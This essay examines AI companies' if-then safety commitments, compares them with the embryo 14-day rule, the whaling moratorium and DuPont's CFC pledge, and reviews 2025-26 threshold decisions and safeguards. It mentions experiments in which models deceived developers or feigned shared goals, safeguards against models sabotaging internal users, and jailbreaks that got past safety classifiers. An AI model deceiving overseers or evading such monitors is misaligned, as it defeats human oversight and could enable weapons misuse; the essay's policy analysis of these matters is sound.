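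Simeon Campos, founder of the French non-profit SaferAI, made a related criticism in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). In established risk management, an organization first states how much risk it will accept and then shows that its risk is below that level. Campos objected that the new AI policies named capabilities without stating an acceptable level of risk. He also disliked the name "responsible scaling" because it presents continued scaling as responsible before anyone has shown that it is.

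Developers can answer part of Campos's criticism with the safety margins they build into their tests. A company that also treats an unclear result as though the model had reached the threshold takes on some of the burden of proof. How much it takes on depends on the size of the margin and on whether the company keeps it when a launch is at stake. Without such a margin, the criticism seems right.

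Waiting for evidence can also make stopping harder. In the meantime, a developer hires people, builds data centres and signs up customers who come to depend on its models. By the time a test shows danger, a pause may cost far more than it would have at the start, as happened with the Tennessee dam. Opponents of shale gas in Europe seem to have reasoned this way. David Reiner of the University of Cambridge told the London conference that they resisted even exploratory wells because they feared a small start would lead to full production. This meant giving up the chance to learn how harmful the wells were.

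Optimists can fairly reply that stopping development now would immediately deprive people of useful products, and for nothing if the danger never appears. Delaying a pause also produces information about the models that no one could get otherwise. So the growth of investment is a reason to set thresholds early and prepare for a pause, but it doesn't prove that development should stop before there is evidence of danger.

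To expose the bias in the default, some critics ask what if-then commitments people would have written in 2020, and propose that companies honour those now. Those commitments might well have included pausing development if a model deceived its developers or pretended to share their goals. Researchers have since observed such behaviour in experiments. On this argument, companies should already have paused until safety researchers agreed on what to do.

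The exercise is useful because people get used to new capabilities. One that would have seemed alarming five years earlier can look ordinary by the time someone sets a threshold, so thresholds may rise as models improve. But nobody signed the imaginary commitments of 2020, and a critic who writes them today already knows which ones models have reached. Some of the real caution from that period also looked excessive later. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The release loosened a precaution, but it probably also reflected what OpenAI had learned about the risk.

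Whether an if-then commitment looks biased also depends on the alternative. It gives pessimists tests and a promise of safeguards that they wouldn't have without a rule, but it favours developers more than a licence they must earn before building a model would. Although optimists and pessimists can both prefer it to the alternative they fear most, it is a compromise with a default that favours one side, so calling it "worldview-agnostic" overstates its neutrality.

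### Fixing safeguards before the danger exists

Others object that such commitments demand too much too early. Nobody has seen an AI model cause a catastrophe, so any list of thresholds and safeguards relies on guesses about future systems, and a requirement based on a bad guess can remain after it stops being useful. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University gave the London conference an example from manufacturing. When engineers understood metal casting poorly, regulators made them add extra metal to cast parts as a precaution. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement remains. Morgan feared that a similar rule for 3D-printed parts would lose much of the benefit of printing them.

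Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts that early commitments are vague and rest on thin evidence. He compares them to a "minimum viable product", a rough first version that a technology company releases to find and fix its faults. He argues that waiting for mature risk management could take decades, and that some of the necessary evidence may not exist until dangerous models do. He would rather have companies publish imperfect commitments and improve them than publish nothing until the science is settled. He also suggests that critics focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

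Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties are a reason to examine his argument carefully, since he asks critics to be patient with those companies, but they don't make the argument wrong. He also criticized the companies in December 2024, noting that they had published few updates and that many developers had no commitments at all.

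His comparison works well for testing. A developer runs evaluations on every major model, so it soon discovers if a test is too easy, too slow or too expensive, and can replace it. The comparison works much less well for the promise to delay. Customers complain about a faulty product within days, but a company may go years without a model that requires it to wait, so nobody may find out that the promise is badly designed until it matters. Companies in other industries rehearse for rare emergencies. A developer could similarly choose a date, act as though its latest model had reached the threshold, and see who would make the decision and how long the safeguards would take.

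Frequent revision isn't a reliable sign of progress either. Karnofsky mentions that Anthropic had already changed its policy to gain flexibility after trying to put it into practice. Such a change might remove a pointless requirement or weaken a useful one. To tell which, readers would need the old wording, the new wording and the evidence that prompted the change.

Governments can't easily copy this method because, as Karnofsky says, each change to a law means another political fight, perhaps with different people in power. He suggests that legislators could require outside audits while leaving the details to companies, set up expert institutes with limited powers, or guide courts on when people can sue. Transformer took a similar position. It thought nobody knew enough to write particular thresholds into law, but it wanted the law to make companies adopt commitments and keep them, because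 competition would otherwise tempt companies to break their promises. A company could then still revise its thresholds as it learned, but it would have to follow the version in force when a model reached a threshold.

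## Embryo research, whaling and CFCs: three older agreements put to the test

Long before AI companies wrote safety frameworks, other people accepted limits that they expected to become hard to follow only much later, if at all. British law lets scientists keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for at most 14 days. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling and to reconsider once scientists knew more about whale stocks. In the 1970s, the American chemical company DuPont promised to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) if science showed that they were harmful. People who disagreed about the reasons for each limit could accept it while it was easy to follow, but all three eventually became difficult.

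Only DuPont's promise has the strict if-then form. The embryo limit is a flat ban, and the whaling moratorium reverses the usual order by stopping the activity first and leaving the evidence for later. But all three put off a difficult question that somebody later had to face.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in July 1978. Four years later, the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for fertility treatment and embryo research. The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) proposed making it a crime to keep an embryo alive outside the body for more than 14 days after fertilisation, not counting time spent frozen.

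Parliament adopted the limit in 1990. Under the present law, as described by the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, research must stop at 14 days or when a structure called the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. According to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*, an American government report had suggested the 14-day limit in 1979, before the committee existed, though the United States never wrote it into law.

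Some of the committee's witnesses thought an embryo had the same right to life as a child, so that no research could be justified. Others thought it was a collection of cells with no claim to protection. Most thought an embryo deserved some respect, but that researchers could weigh that respect against the benefits of their work. The committee declined to say when life or personhood begins and asked instead how people ought to treat an embryo. This is close to what Sunstein calls conceptual descent.

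The descent didn't produce a single time limit, because each reason supported a different one. The nervous system begins to form around day 22 or 23, so people who cared only about pain could allow research until a few days before then, to be safe. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed 17 days and the British Medical Association 14. The Medical Research Council preferred the end of implantation, at 11 to 13 days, when the embryo has finished embedding itself in the womb. Some groups would have stopped when implantation begins, on about day six.

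The committee chose a point just before the primitive streak forms, which happens at about 15 days. The streak is a heaping-up of cells that marks the last stage at which one embryo can become identical twins, so it can count as the start of an individual. The committee admitted that no single stage was biologically decisive, but thought it had to set a precise limit to calm public anxiety. Warnock later defended the choice on practical grounds, and BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14".

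The committee never fully agreed. Three of its 16 members opposed all research on embryos. Four more accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but objected to creating them for research, which left nine in favour of the whole proposal. In the House of Lords that October, the Marquess of Reading asked for the theory that the committee had left out. He argued that experiments could be justified only if the embryo was not a human person with a right to life, according to Hansard's *Human Fertilisation Warnock Report*, the official record of the debate.

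Parliament didn't supply it either. Ministers drafted two alternative clauses, one permitting research under strict limits and one effectively banning it, and let members choose. Veitch called this a "neat sidestep" in *U.K. Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo*. In April 1990, the House of Commons voted to permit research by 364 votes to 193.

Everyone had put off the question of how valuable research after day 14 would be. Nobody in 1984 could keep an embryo alive for nearly that long, so scientists didn't have to give up any research they could already do. The committee considered the possibility of growing a child entirely in the laboratory, but judged it to be well beyond the period it could hope to predict.

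In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York grew human embryos for 12 to 13 days, then ended the experiments because of the 14-day limit. BioNews' *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* reported that some commentators were already asking whether longer experiments would help to explain miscarriage and infertility. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out that embryos previously would not have survived to 14 days, whereas researchers now destroy them at that point because the law requires it.

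The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines influence laboratories and journals in many countries, responded in May 2021. Its 2016 guidelines had listed growing embryos past 14 days among prohibited activities. In the new guidelines, the society removed it from that list and set no other limit. The society called for public discussion in each country and said a specialist review could consider individual proposals for longer experiments where the public broadly supported them and the law allowed them. This changed the profession's position without altering British criminal law.

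Only Parliament can change the limit. In 2024, the British regulator recommended extending it to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). In answer to a question in July 2025, the health department said it had "no current plans" to do so (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025). In June 2026, Baroness Deech, a former head of the regulator, asked the Lords to consider letting ministers extend the limit by order. The minister answered that the government had no time to reform the Act in that session (Parallel Parliament transcript, 2026).

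The regulator, the HFEA, doesn't seem to be pressing hard on the 14-day limit. Its briefing *House of Lords debate* (2026) asked for powers to fine clinics and oversee online services but didn't mention the limit. In December 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics was still asking, on a web page for its *Public dialogue*, whether it was time to revisit the rule.

The limit has lasted partly because people who object to embryo research now defend the limit. The campaign group Right To Life UK calls experiments before 14 days inhumane, yet describes the limit as a vital safeguard. On Rawls's test this is a modus vivendi, since the group would presumably ban the research altogether if it had the votes. Supporters of the research also have reason to protect the limit, because reopening the law would give their opponents a chance to restrict the research further.

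Public opinion is harder to judge. Right To Life UK points out that 4,643 of the 4,779 members of the public who answered one question in the regulator's consultation opposed loosening the safeguards on experiments. That is 97 percent, but people chose whether to reply, and the group had given its supporters an online tool for replying. The Nuffield Council mentions evidence of some public support for an extension.

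The benefits lost by keeping the limit are also easy to overlook, because nobody can identify the patients whom the missing research would have helped. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that favours 28 days, argues that the limit even discourages projects that would end slightly before day 14.

The 14-day limit has stayed in place while other restrictions have changed. On 10 November 2026, the Dutch Senate voted by 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, a practice that four of Warnock's colleagues had objected to. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that the new law still requires scientists to stop at 14 days.

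### The moratorium on commercial whaling

The International Whaling Commission was created by a 1946 treaty whose members wanted both to conserve whales and to allow "the orderly development of the whaling industry". For decades it conserved whales poorly. From the mid-1970s, it set catch limits with a formula that required better estimates of whale numbers than scientists could usually provide.

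In July 1982, the Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. It also promised to keep the decision under review, "based upon the best scientific advice", and to assess its effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits by 1990 at the latest.

Some governments supported the moratorium because nobody could say how many whales a fleet could safely kill. Others opposed all commercial whaling. Australia had closed its last whaling station in 1978, and an inquiry led by the judge Sydney Frost had then advised it to oppose whaling, partly because whales might be highly intelligent and harpoons killed them cruelly. The government adopted that policy in 1979. A country with these views could vote for a text about scientific uncertainty without first persuading other countries to share its views on whales.

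The members therefore put off deciding whether they would permit whaling if scientists found a safe way to do it. While scientists had no such method, governments that wanted better whale counts and those that wanted no whaling could vote the same way every year.

The Commission's Scientific Committee spent much of the following decade looking for one. Several teams designed competing rules for setting catches and tested them on computer models of whale populations over 100 simulated years. The tests included biased counts and false records of past catches, to see whether the simulated whales would survive even when the data were wrong. In 1991, the committee chose a rule by the British scientist Justin Cooke. The rule, known as the Revised Management Procedure, needs only past catches and estimates of current numbers, with a measure of how uncertain the estimates are. It allows no catch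 from a stock below 54 percent of its original size, and it sets lower limits when the counts are less certain.

At its 1993 meeting in Kyoto, the Commission declined to adopt the finished procedure, which its Scientific Committee had unanimously recommended. Philip Hammond, the British biologist who chaired the committee, resigned. In his letter, he asked what the committee was for if the Commission treated its unanimous advice on such an important matter with contempt.

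The Commission accepted the procedure a year later, but only as part of a larger scheme. Members first had to agree on inspectors, observers and other checks on whaling fleets. Those talks reached an impasse in 2006, so the procedure has never replaced the zero limits.

The demand for inspection was probably a pretext for some governments, but there was also a sound reason for it, since a safe catch limit doesn't protect whales if fleets ignore it. Around the same time, Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had killed about 48,000 humpback whales in the Southern Hemisphere after the Second World War while reporting fewer than 3,000. Governments that would have accepted whaling under honest supervision could ask for more inspection, but so could governments that would never have accepted it, and outsiders couldn't easily tell them apart.

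The whaling countries left the agreement in different ways. Norway formally objected in 1982, as the treaty allows, so the moratorium never bound it. Norway suspended commercial hunting after the 1987 season and resumed in 1993, setting its own quotas with the procedure the Commission hadn't put into use. It later changed one of the procedure's settings in a way that allows larger catches.

Iceland hadn't objected to the moratorium. It left the Commission in 1992, complaining that the members had no intention of allowing whaling again. It rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that exempted it from the ban, and its whalers resumed commercial hunting in 2006.

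Japan did object, but withdrew the objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. In 1987 it began hunting under the treaty's exception for scientific research, and it sold the meat. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for purposes of scientific research. In 2018, Japan asked the Commission to allow some commercial whaling again and lost by 41 votes to 27. It left the Commission the following June and has since hunted commercially in its own waters.

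The moratorium has still achieved much of what its supporters wanted. Most former whaling countries have stopped, and several stocks have grown. But the 1982 text gave whaling countries reason to expect that better science could lead to new catch limits, and when that science was available, too few members changed their votes. Iceland and Japan could fairly say that they had waited for this evidence and that some other members were never going to act on it.

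### DuPont's promise about CFCs

DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer.

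A DuPont executive told Congress that year that the company would stop making any CFC that credible scientific evidence showed to be a threat to health. DuPont repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements in 1975. Nobody else signed it, so it wasn't an agreement in the ordinary sense, but it appealed to people with opposite forecasts. DuPont considered Molina and Rowland's theory unproven and expected more research to support its own view. Someone who believed the theory could expect the same research to end production, and undecided legislators had a reason to wait.

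DuPont's promise deliberately left open how likely CFCs were to be harmful. It also left most of the terms for stopping open. DuPont didn't say how much ozone loss would count as a threat, how certain scientists would have to be or how quickly it would stop, and it kept the right to decide all of this itself.

DuPont began looking for substitutes in the 1970s. It found some promising chemicals, but they would cost more than CFCs, and it cut back the research around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. The optimist in the earlier calculation likewise saw little point in preparing for a threshold he didn't expect to reach. DuPont resumed the research in 1986, after British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. It said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them.

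Governments created that market in September 1987, when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists hadn't yet settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole.

In February 1988, three US senators wrote to DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, to remind him of the old promise. He refused on 4 March, writing that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic reductions and that nobody had measured how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone. Eleven days later, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists organized by NASA with other agencies, reported that ozone over the most populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent from 1969 to 1986, more than natural variation could explain. The panel also concluded that chlorine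 from human-made chemicals was mainly responsible for the Antarctic ozone hole.

On 24 March, less than three weeks after Heckert's refusal, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. A DuPont scientist, Mack McFarland, had served on the panel, so the company's managers heard the case from an employee they trusted.

This looks like the best example of a company keeping a conditional promise, and the timing strongly suggests that the evidence mattered. But DuPont had other reasons. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. The Protocol had already committed its largest markets to deep cuts, so customers would need replacements and rivals couldn't take over the old business. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont supported regulation partly because it expected to profit from selling the substitutes.

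In terms of the earlier calculation, the panel raised v, the value of stopping, while the Protocol and the substitutes had already reduced c, its cost. Nobody can tell from one decision which change was large enough to matter by itself. DuPont had also promised in the 1970s to stop producing the chemicals. In 1988 it announced only a gradual withdrawal as replacements became available, and it went on selling CFCs for years.

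The Montreal Protocol dealt with new evidence more systematically. It required its members to reassess their controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with expert panels reporting beforehand on the science and the available technology. This is an example of planned adaptation. If the members couldn't reach consensus on a response, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of their consumption of the controlled chemicals could tighten the cuts for everyone, and individual countries didn't have to ratify the change.

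The members of the Montreal Protocol soon revised it. In London in 1990, they agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for industrialized countries forward to 1996. Each revision was easier to accept because companies had made progress on substitutes since the last one. Some of the first substitutes still damaged ozone, and others turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which the members agreed in 2016 to reduce.

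### Price, exit and who judged the evidence

The cases differ most in who could decide that the evidence was good enough, and in what parties lost by keeping the rule or leaving it.

| | Embryo limit | Whaling moratorium | DuPont's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged whether to act on new evidence | Parliament | Member governments, by a three-quarters vote | DuPont |
| Cost of keeping the rule when it was tested | Whatever scientists could learn after day 14 | A small industry in a few countries | About 2 percent of revenue, some of it recoverable |
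| Cost of leaving | Prosecution | Little for countries that had objected, diplomatic pressure for others | Reputation and trouble with Congress |

New evidence settled a dispute only where the parties disagreed about facts. DuPont had said that the case against CFCs was unproven, and the Ozone Trends Panel removed most of that objection. The whale scientists answered their question just as thoroughly, but some governments opposed whaling on principle, and their position didn't depend on the answer. The 2016 embryo experiments showed what scientists could do, which had no bearing on what respect an embryo deserves. A convincing AI evaluation might likewise persuade executives who doubt that a model is dangerous, but not those who object only to the losses a delay would cause.

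Like the American programmes of planned adaptation, the Whaling Commission kept the scientists who assessed the evidence separate from the members who decided, and the members didn't follow the scientists' unanimous advice. The separation did stop governments from claiming that no safe procedure existed, which made the remaining disagreement easier to see, but it gave nobody the power to resolve that disagreement. DuPont's arrangement looked much worse, since the company judged its own product, but an outside panel made the company's old position very hard to defend.

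The Whaling Commission and the Montreal Protocol's members both promised to review their rules, but the reviews worked differently. Changing a catch limit requires three-quarters of the votes cast, and the limits stay at zero until enough countries agree on something else. Opponents of whaling could therefore keep the moratorium without passing anything new. The Protocol's members needed a smaller majority, and most wanted similar changes once the evidence came in.

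The Commission probably could not have avoided its deadlock by promising in 1982 to resume whaling as soon as its scientists had found a safe method, because governments that opposed whaling on principle would have had no reason to support the text. The moratorium got 25 of the 32 votes cast for or against and needed 24, so it would have failed if two of its supporters had voted no. Any agreement probably required the vagueness that caused the later quarrel, as Stix and Maas's worry about brittle agreements would suggest.

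The consequences of leaving an agreement could also change while it was in force. Japan withdrew its objection to keep its boats fishing in American waters, but the United States was already reserving those waters for its own fleet, and Japanese boats lost access within a few years. By 2019, Japan had much less to lose by leaving. In Britain, by contrast, a scientist who grew a human embryo for 15 days would still be committing a crime, however the politics of embryo research had changed since 1990.

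The embryo limit is the most exact of the three rules and has produced the least argument about compliance. Laboratories can count days, and inspectors can check records. Its precision hasn't helped anyone decide whether 28 days would be better than 14. The original choice offers little guidance, because the committee's witnesses supported different numbers for different reasons. People who draw the line where twinning stops being possible have no obvious reason to accept 28 days, while people who worry about pain would first need to know what the nervous system can do by then.

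### What three cases can support

Historians remember these three cases partly because something dramatic happened, and in each one the question that people had put off did come up. The sample leaves out conditional promises whose conditions never arose, and promises that companies broke or kept without anyone noticing. It therefore can't show how often such commitments hold.

The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. The embryo limit is a criminal law, the moratorium is part of a treaty that countries can leave, and DuPont's promise was voluntary. The embryo limit may have survived because of its criminal penalties, because the losses it causes are less visible than those from ending an industry, or because scientists have been able to reach it for only about a decade.

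People can disagree even about whether these agreements succeeded. Someone who wants to protect embryos can count the 14-day limit as a success because it still stands, while a researcher who studies miscarriage might count it as a failure because Parliament has never seriously reconsidered it since scientists became able to keep embryos alive that long. Conservationists and Norwegian whalers would disagree similarly about the whaling moratorium.

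A few cases can still disprove a general rule. The whaling dispute shows that parties can disagree about what to do even when scientists agree on the facts and the parties have promised to consult the science. The embryo limit shows that people don't always abandon a restriction as soon as technology gives them something to gain by dropping it. DuPont's decision shows that a company can give up a profitable product after promising to do so, though a treaty and replacement products made the promise easier to keep.

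Estimating how often such promises hold would require a different method. Researchers would have to list conditional commitments without knowing how they turned out, much as Koremenos sampled international agreements at random, and then track whether each condition arose and what the parties did. They would also need to record how much the parties stood to lose by complying at that point, since a promise to give up 2 percent of revenue is much easier to keep than a promise to stop selling a company's main product.

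## AI thresholds that were met by adding safeguards

In 2025, AI developers began having to act on their if-then commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI each concluded that a new model had reached one of their thresholds, or that they couldn't rule this out. In the four cases below, the company added or kept the required type of safeguard and released the model.

| Model | Threshold | What the developer concluded |
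|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Significantly helping people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Could not rule it out |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, July 2025) | Meaningfully helping a novice to create severe biological harm | No definitive evidence, but treated as reached |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) | Removing existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations | Could not rule it out, so treated as reached |
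| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, September 2026) | "CB-1": significantly helping people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | Reached |

### Acting without proof

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Every Anthropic model before Claude Opus 4 ran under ASL-2. Anthropic described the policy as requiring the stricter ASL-3 protections for any model that had reached the weapons threshold or that the company hadn't yet established was far enough below it.

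According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than the company's previous model on some proxy tasks for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic launched Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections while still working out whether it needed them, and said it might go back to ASL-2. The company called this decision precautionary, but its policy already required the stricter protections when results were unclear.

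OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "High" capability as a level that requires stronger safeguards. The company applied this label to ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for its user, on mixed evidence. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the product, ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. On 350 questions about fixing failed virology experiments, ChatGPT agent did no better than older models.

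Seven invited experts thought ChatGPT agent could greatly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought beginners would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could delay even a semi-experienced person by months. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had been close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together put a model over it. It made the same decision about GPT-5 that August.

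In November 2025, OpenAI predicted that its models would soon reach the High level in cybersecurity as well. It used three tests: hacking competitions, finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, and attacking simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, was the first to pass all three. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones. The security company Irregular also tested the model on another set of multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of them.

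In these three cases, the developer added safeguards without settling how likely the model was to be dangerous. "We can't rule it out" is a low-level reason of the kind Sunstein had in mind, because a manager who thinks the model is probably harmless can accept it as easily as one who thinks it is dangerous, and without admitting that his forecast was wrong. But the system cards don't record what individual managers believed, so they can't show that any of them disagreed.

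### A laboratory trial with novices

A randomized trial by Hong and colleagues is the closest anyone has come to testing the weapons threshold directly. It was published in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. The researchers asked 153 novices to carry out harmless laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. The core sequence was completed by 5.2 percent of those with AI (about four people) and 6.6 percent of those without it (about five), a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

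The result is good evidence that models of that period didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the novices with AI did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks.

OpenAI had run a quicker study before it released ChatGPT agent. People trained in sciences other than biology answered long questions about making anthrax or abrin, a plant poison. On abrin, they averaged 50.5 percent with ChatGPT agent and 44.7 percent without any AI model. On anthrax, the averages were 36.9 and 37.8 percent. The study was too small to detect anything but a big effect. It also tested the product with its safeguards on, so it couldn't show what the model would have done without them.

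Waiting for a trial like Hong's before acting would have taken Anthropic most of a year and produced an ambiguous result about a model it had since replaced. This is a strong argument for acting while still uncertain. It also means the optimists of 2025 were never shown to be wrong about those models.

Anthropic became more confident about later models. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's assessments, records that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" CB-1 and that its advice could save even experts substantial time. By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1. The trial used older models, so it can't confirm or contradict those judgments.

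### Whether the safeguards were good enough

ASL-3 covers both dangers in Karnofsky's weapons example, misuse by customers and theft of the model. For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous material as it appears. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The company also introduced more than 100 security controls. It limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights, and required a second person to approve each request for access to the weights.

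Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires tests showing that attackers are "highly unlikely" to get consistent help from the model. Anthropic deliberately didn't specify how many hours testers should spend or what counts as passing, and it judged for itself that it had met the standard. Outside testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company said it had identified fixes.

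OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse dangerous requests and planned to ban users who kept making them. It also added a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology and a slower model that then checks whether each answer is safe to show. On deliberately difficult examples, the slower model caught about 84 percent of the dangerous material, and roughly a third of what it flagged was harmless.

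Outsiders tested these defences more openly than they had tested Anthropic's. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal jailbreaks (methods that work on many different requests), and OpenAI patched them all before release. The research group FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the product and found three partial weaknesses, but thought the product resisted biological jailbreaks better than other models the group had tested comparably. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for classifying the product as High without definitive evidence.

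Before the launch, OpenAI also added protections against a model helping experts make known biological weapons. Its threshold concerned novices and didn't require this, but the company's advisers worried that a model could help experts too. OpenAI had to consider the purpose of the rule, as Dworkin would have expected.

GPT-5.3-Codex's defences did worse. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks that would get past its main monitor, and found six complete and 14 partial ones. The UK AI Security Institute found one in about ten hours that worked on 78 percent of the forbidden requests it tried, given up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI decided the testers' jailbreaks were no reason to delay the launch, because it had other layers of protection and would fix the gaps.

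That decision may have been reasonable, since the testers had attacked earlier models and only one part of the defences. But OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company judged that its safeguards met this standard both in July 2025, when it had patched every universal jailbreak the Institute had found, and in February 2026, when known ones remained. Words such as "sufficiently" give a developer as much discretion as "adequately" did in the Seoul commitments.

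### Requirements that changed close to a release

A new version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Opus 4. The previous version had required ASL-3 security to protect the model weights against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version also excluded the employees best placed to steal the weights, those who had or could request access to the systems that process them.

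In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a journalist accused the company of retreating from its promises as it launched the model. Anthropic may have had a good reason to make ASL-3 easier to meet, since it is very hard to stop a determined thief whose job involves handling the weights. It also promised stronger protection at higher safety levels. But it made the change just before it had to meet the standard.

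OpenAI's late change was a matter of interpretation. Its framework called for safeguards against misuse by customers, and also for safeguards on internal use of a model with High cyber capability, in case the model deceived or sabotaged the people working with it. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards on internal use. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation and the company's denial.

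In its defence, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". The company said it had always meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. It published this explanation in the system card on the day of the release. It also acknowledged that it had no robust test for such independence and relied on indirect ones.

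Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the original wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites two other commentators who agreed with Calvin, but it draws on the Midas Project's research, so it isn't independent of the accusation. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had put the internal safeguards in place properly.

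OpenAI handled the same kind of uncertainty in opposite ways. It protected the public against cyberattacks because it couldn't rule out that the model was capable of them. Inside the company, it didn't apply the full safeguards because it had no evidence that the model could work independently for long enough. OpenAI explained the difference by saying that misuse by outsiders was the more immediate danger. But the more lenient approach also meant that OpenAI didn't have to restrict its own use of the model, and critics can reasonably ask whether that influenced how it read the framework.

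The dispute has legal consequences because SB 53, the California law that makes these frameworks binding, took effect in January 2026. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied, and the state attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating.

In May 2026, Anthropic revised another threshold, CB-2. It concerns new chemical or biological weapons and is more serious than CB-1, which concerns known ones. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the old version as covering models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new version, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the process of developing such a weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model that greatly speeds up a team of experts without replacing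 them could meet the old definition and not the new one.

The revision took effect two days before the date of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. It probably made no difference to that model, which Anthropic judged to be no more capable than its best existing model. The revision could matter more for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic found had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Outsiders would need to see the model's results under both definitions to know whether the new wording affected that finding.

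### How much the developers gave up

The companies disclosed only modest burdens from the safeguards. Anthropic expected its classifiers to need a "moderate" amount of extra computing power and occasionally to block harmless requests. Under the ASL-3 standard, it expected 5 to 10 percent of staff to work on security, and it reported 5.2 percent. It reported no delay to Opus 4.

OpenAI explained in *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, that it would send high-risk requests to a less capable model and expected this to affect very little traffic. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, the company also held back full access through its API, which lets other companies build a model into their own products. Paying ChatGPT customers could use GPT-5.3-Codex immediately, so the restriction delayed one way of selling the model but not its release.

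These cases barely tested whether companies would keep their commitments when safeguards are expensive. In the earlier calculation, an optimist who valued the safeguards at 40 would break his promise if they cost 100. If they cost 20, both he and the pessimist would keep their promises, even with nothing to lose by leaving. When safeguards are cheap and the product can still go on sale, a company's compliance doesn't show whether an optimist or a pessimist runs it.

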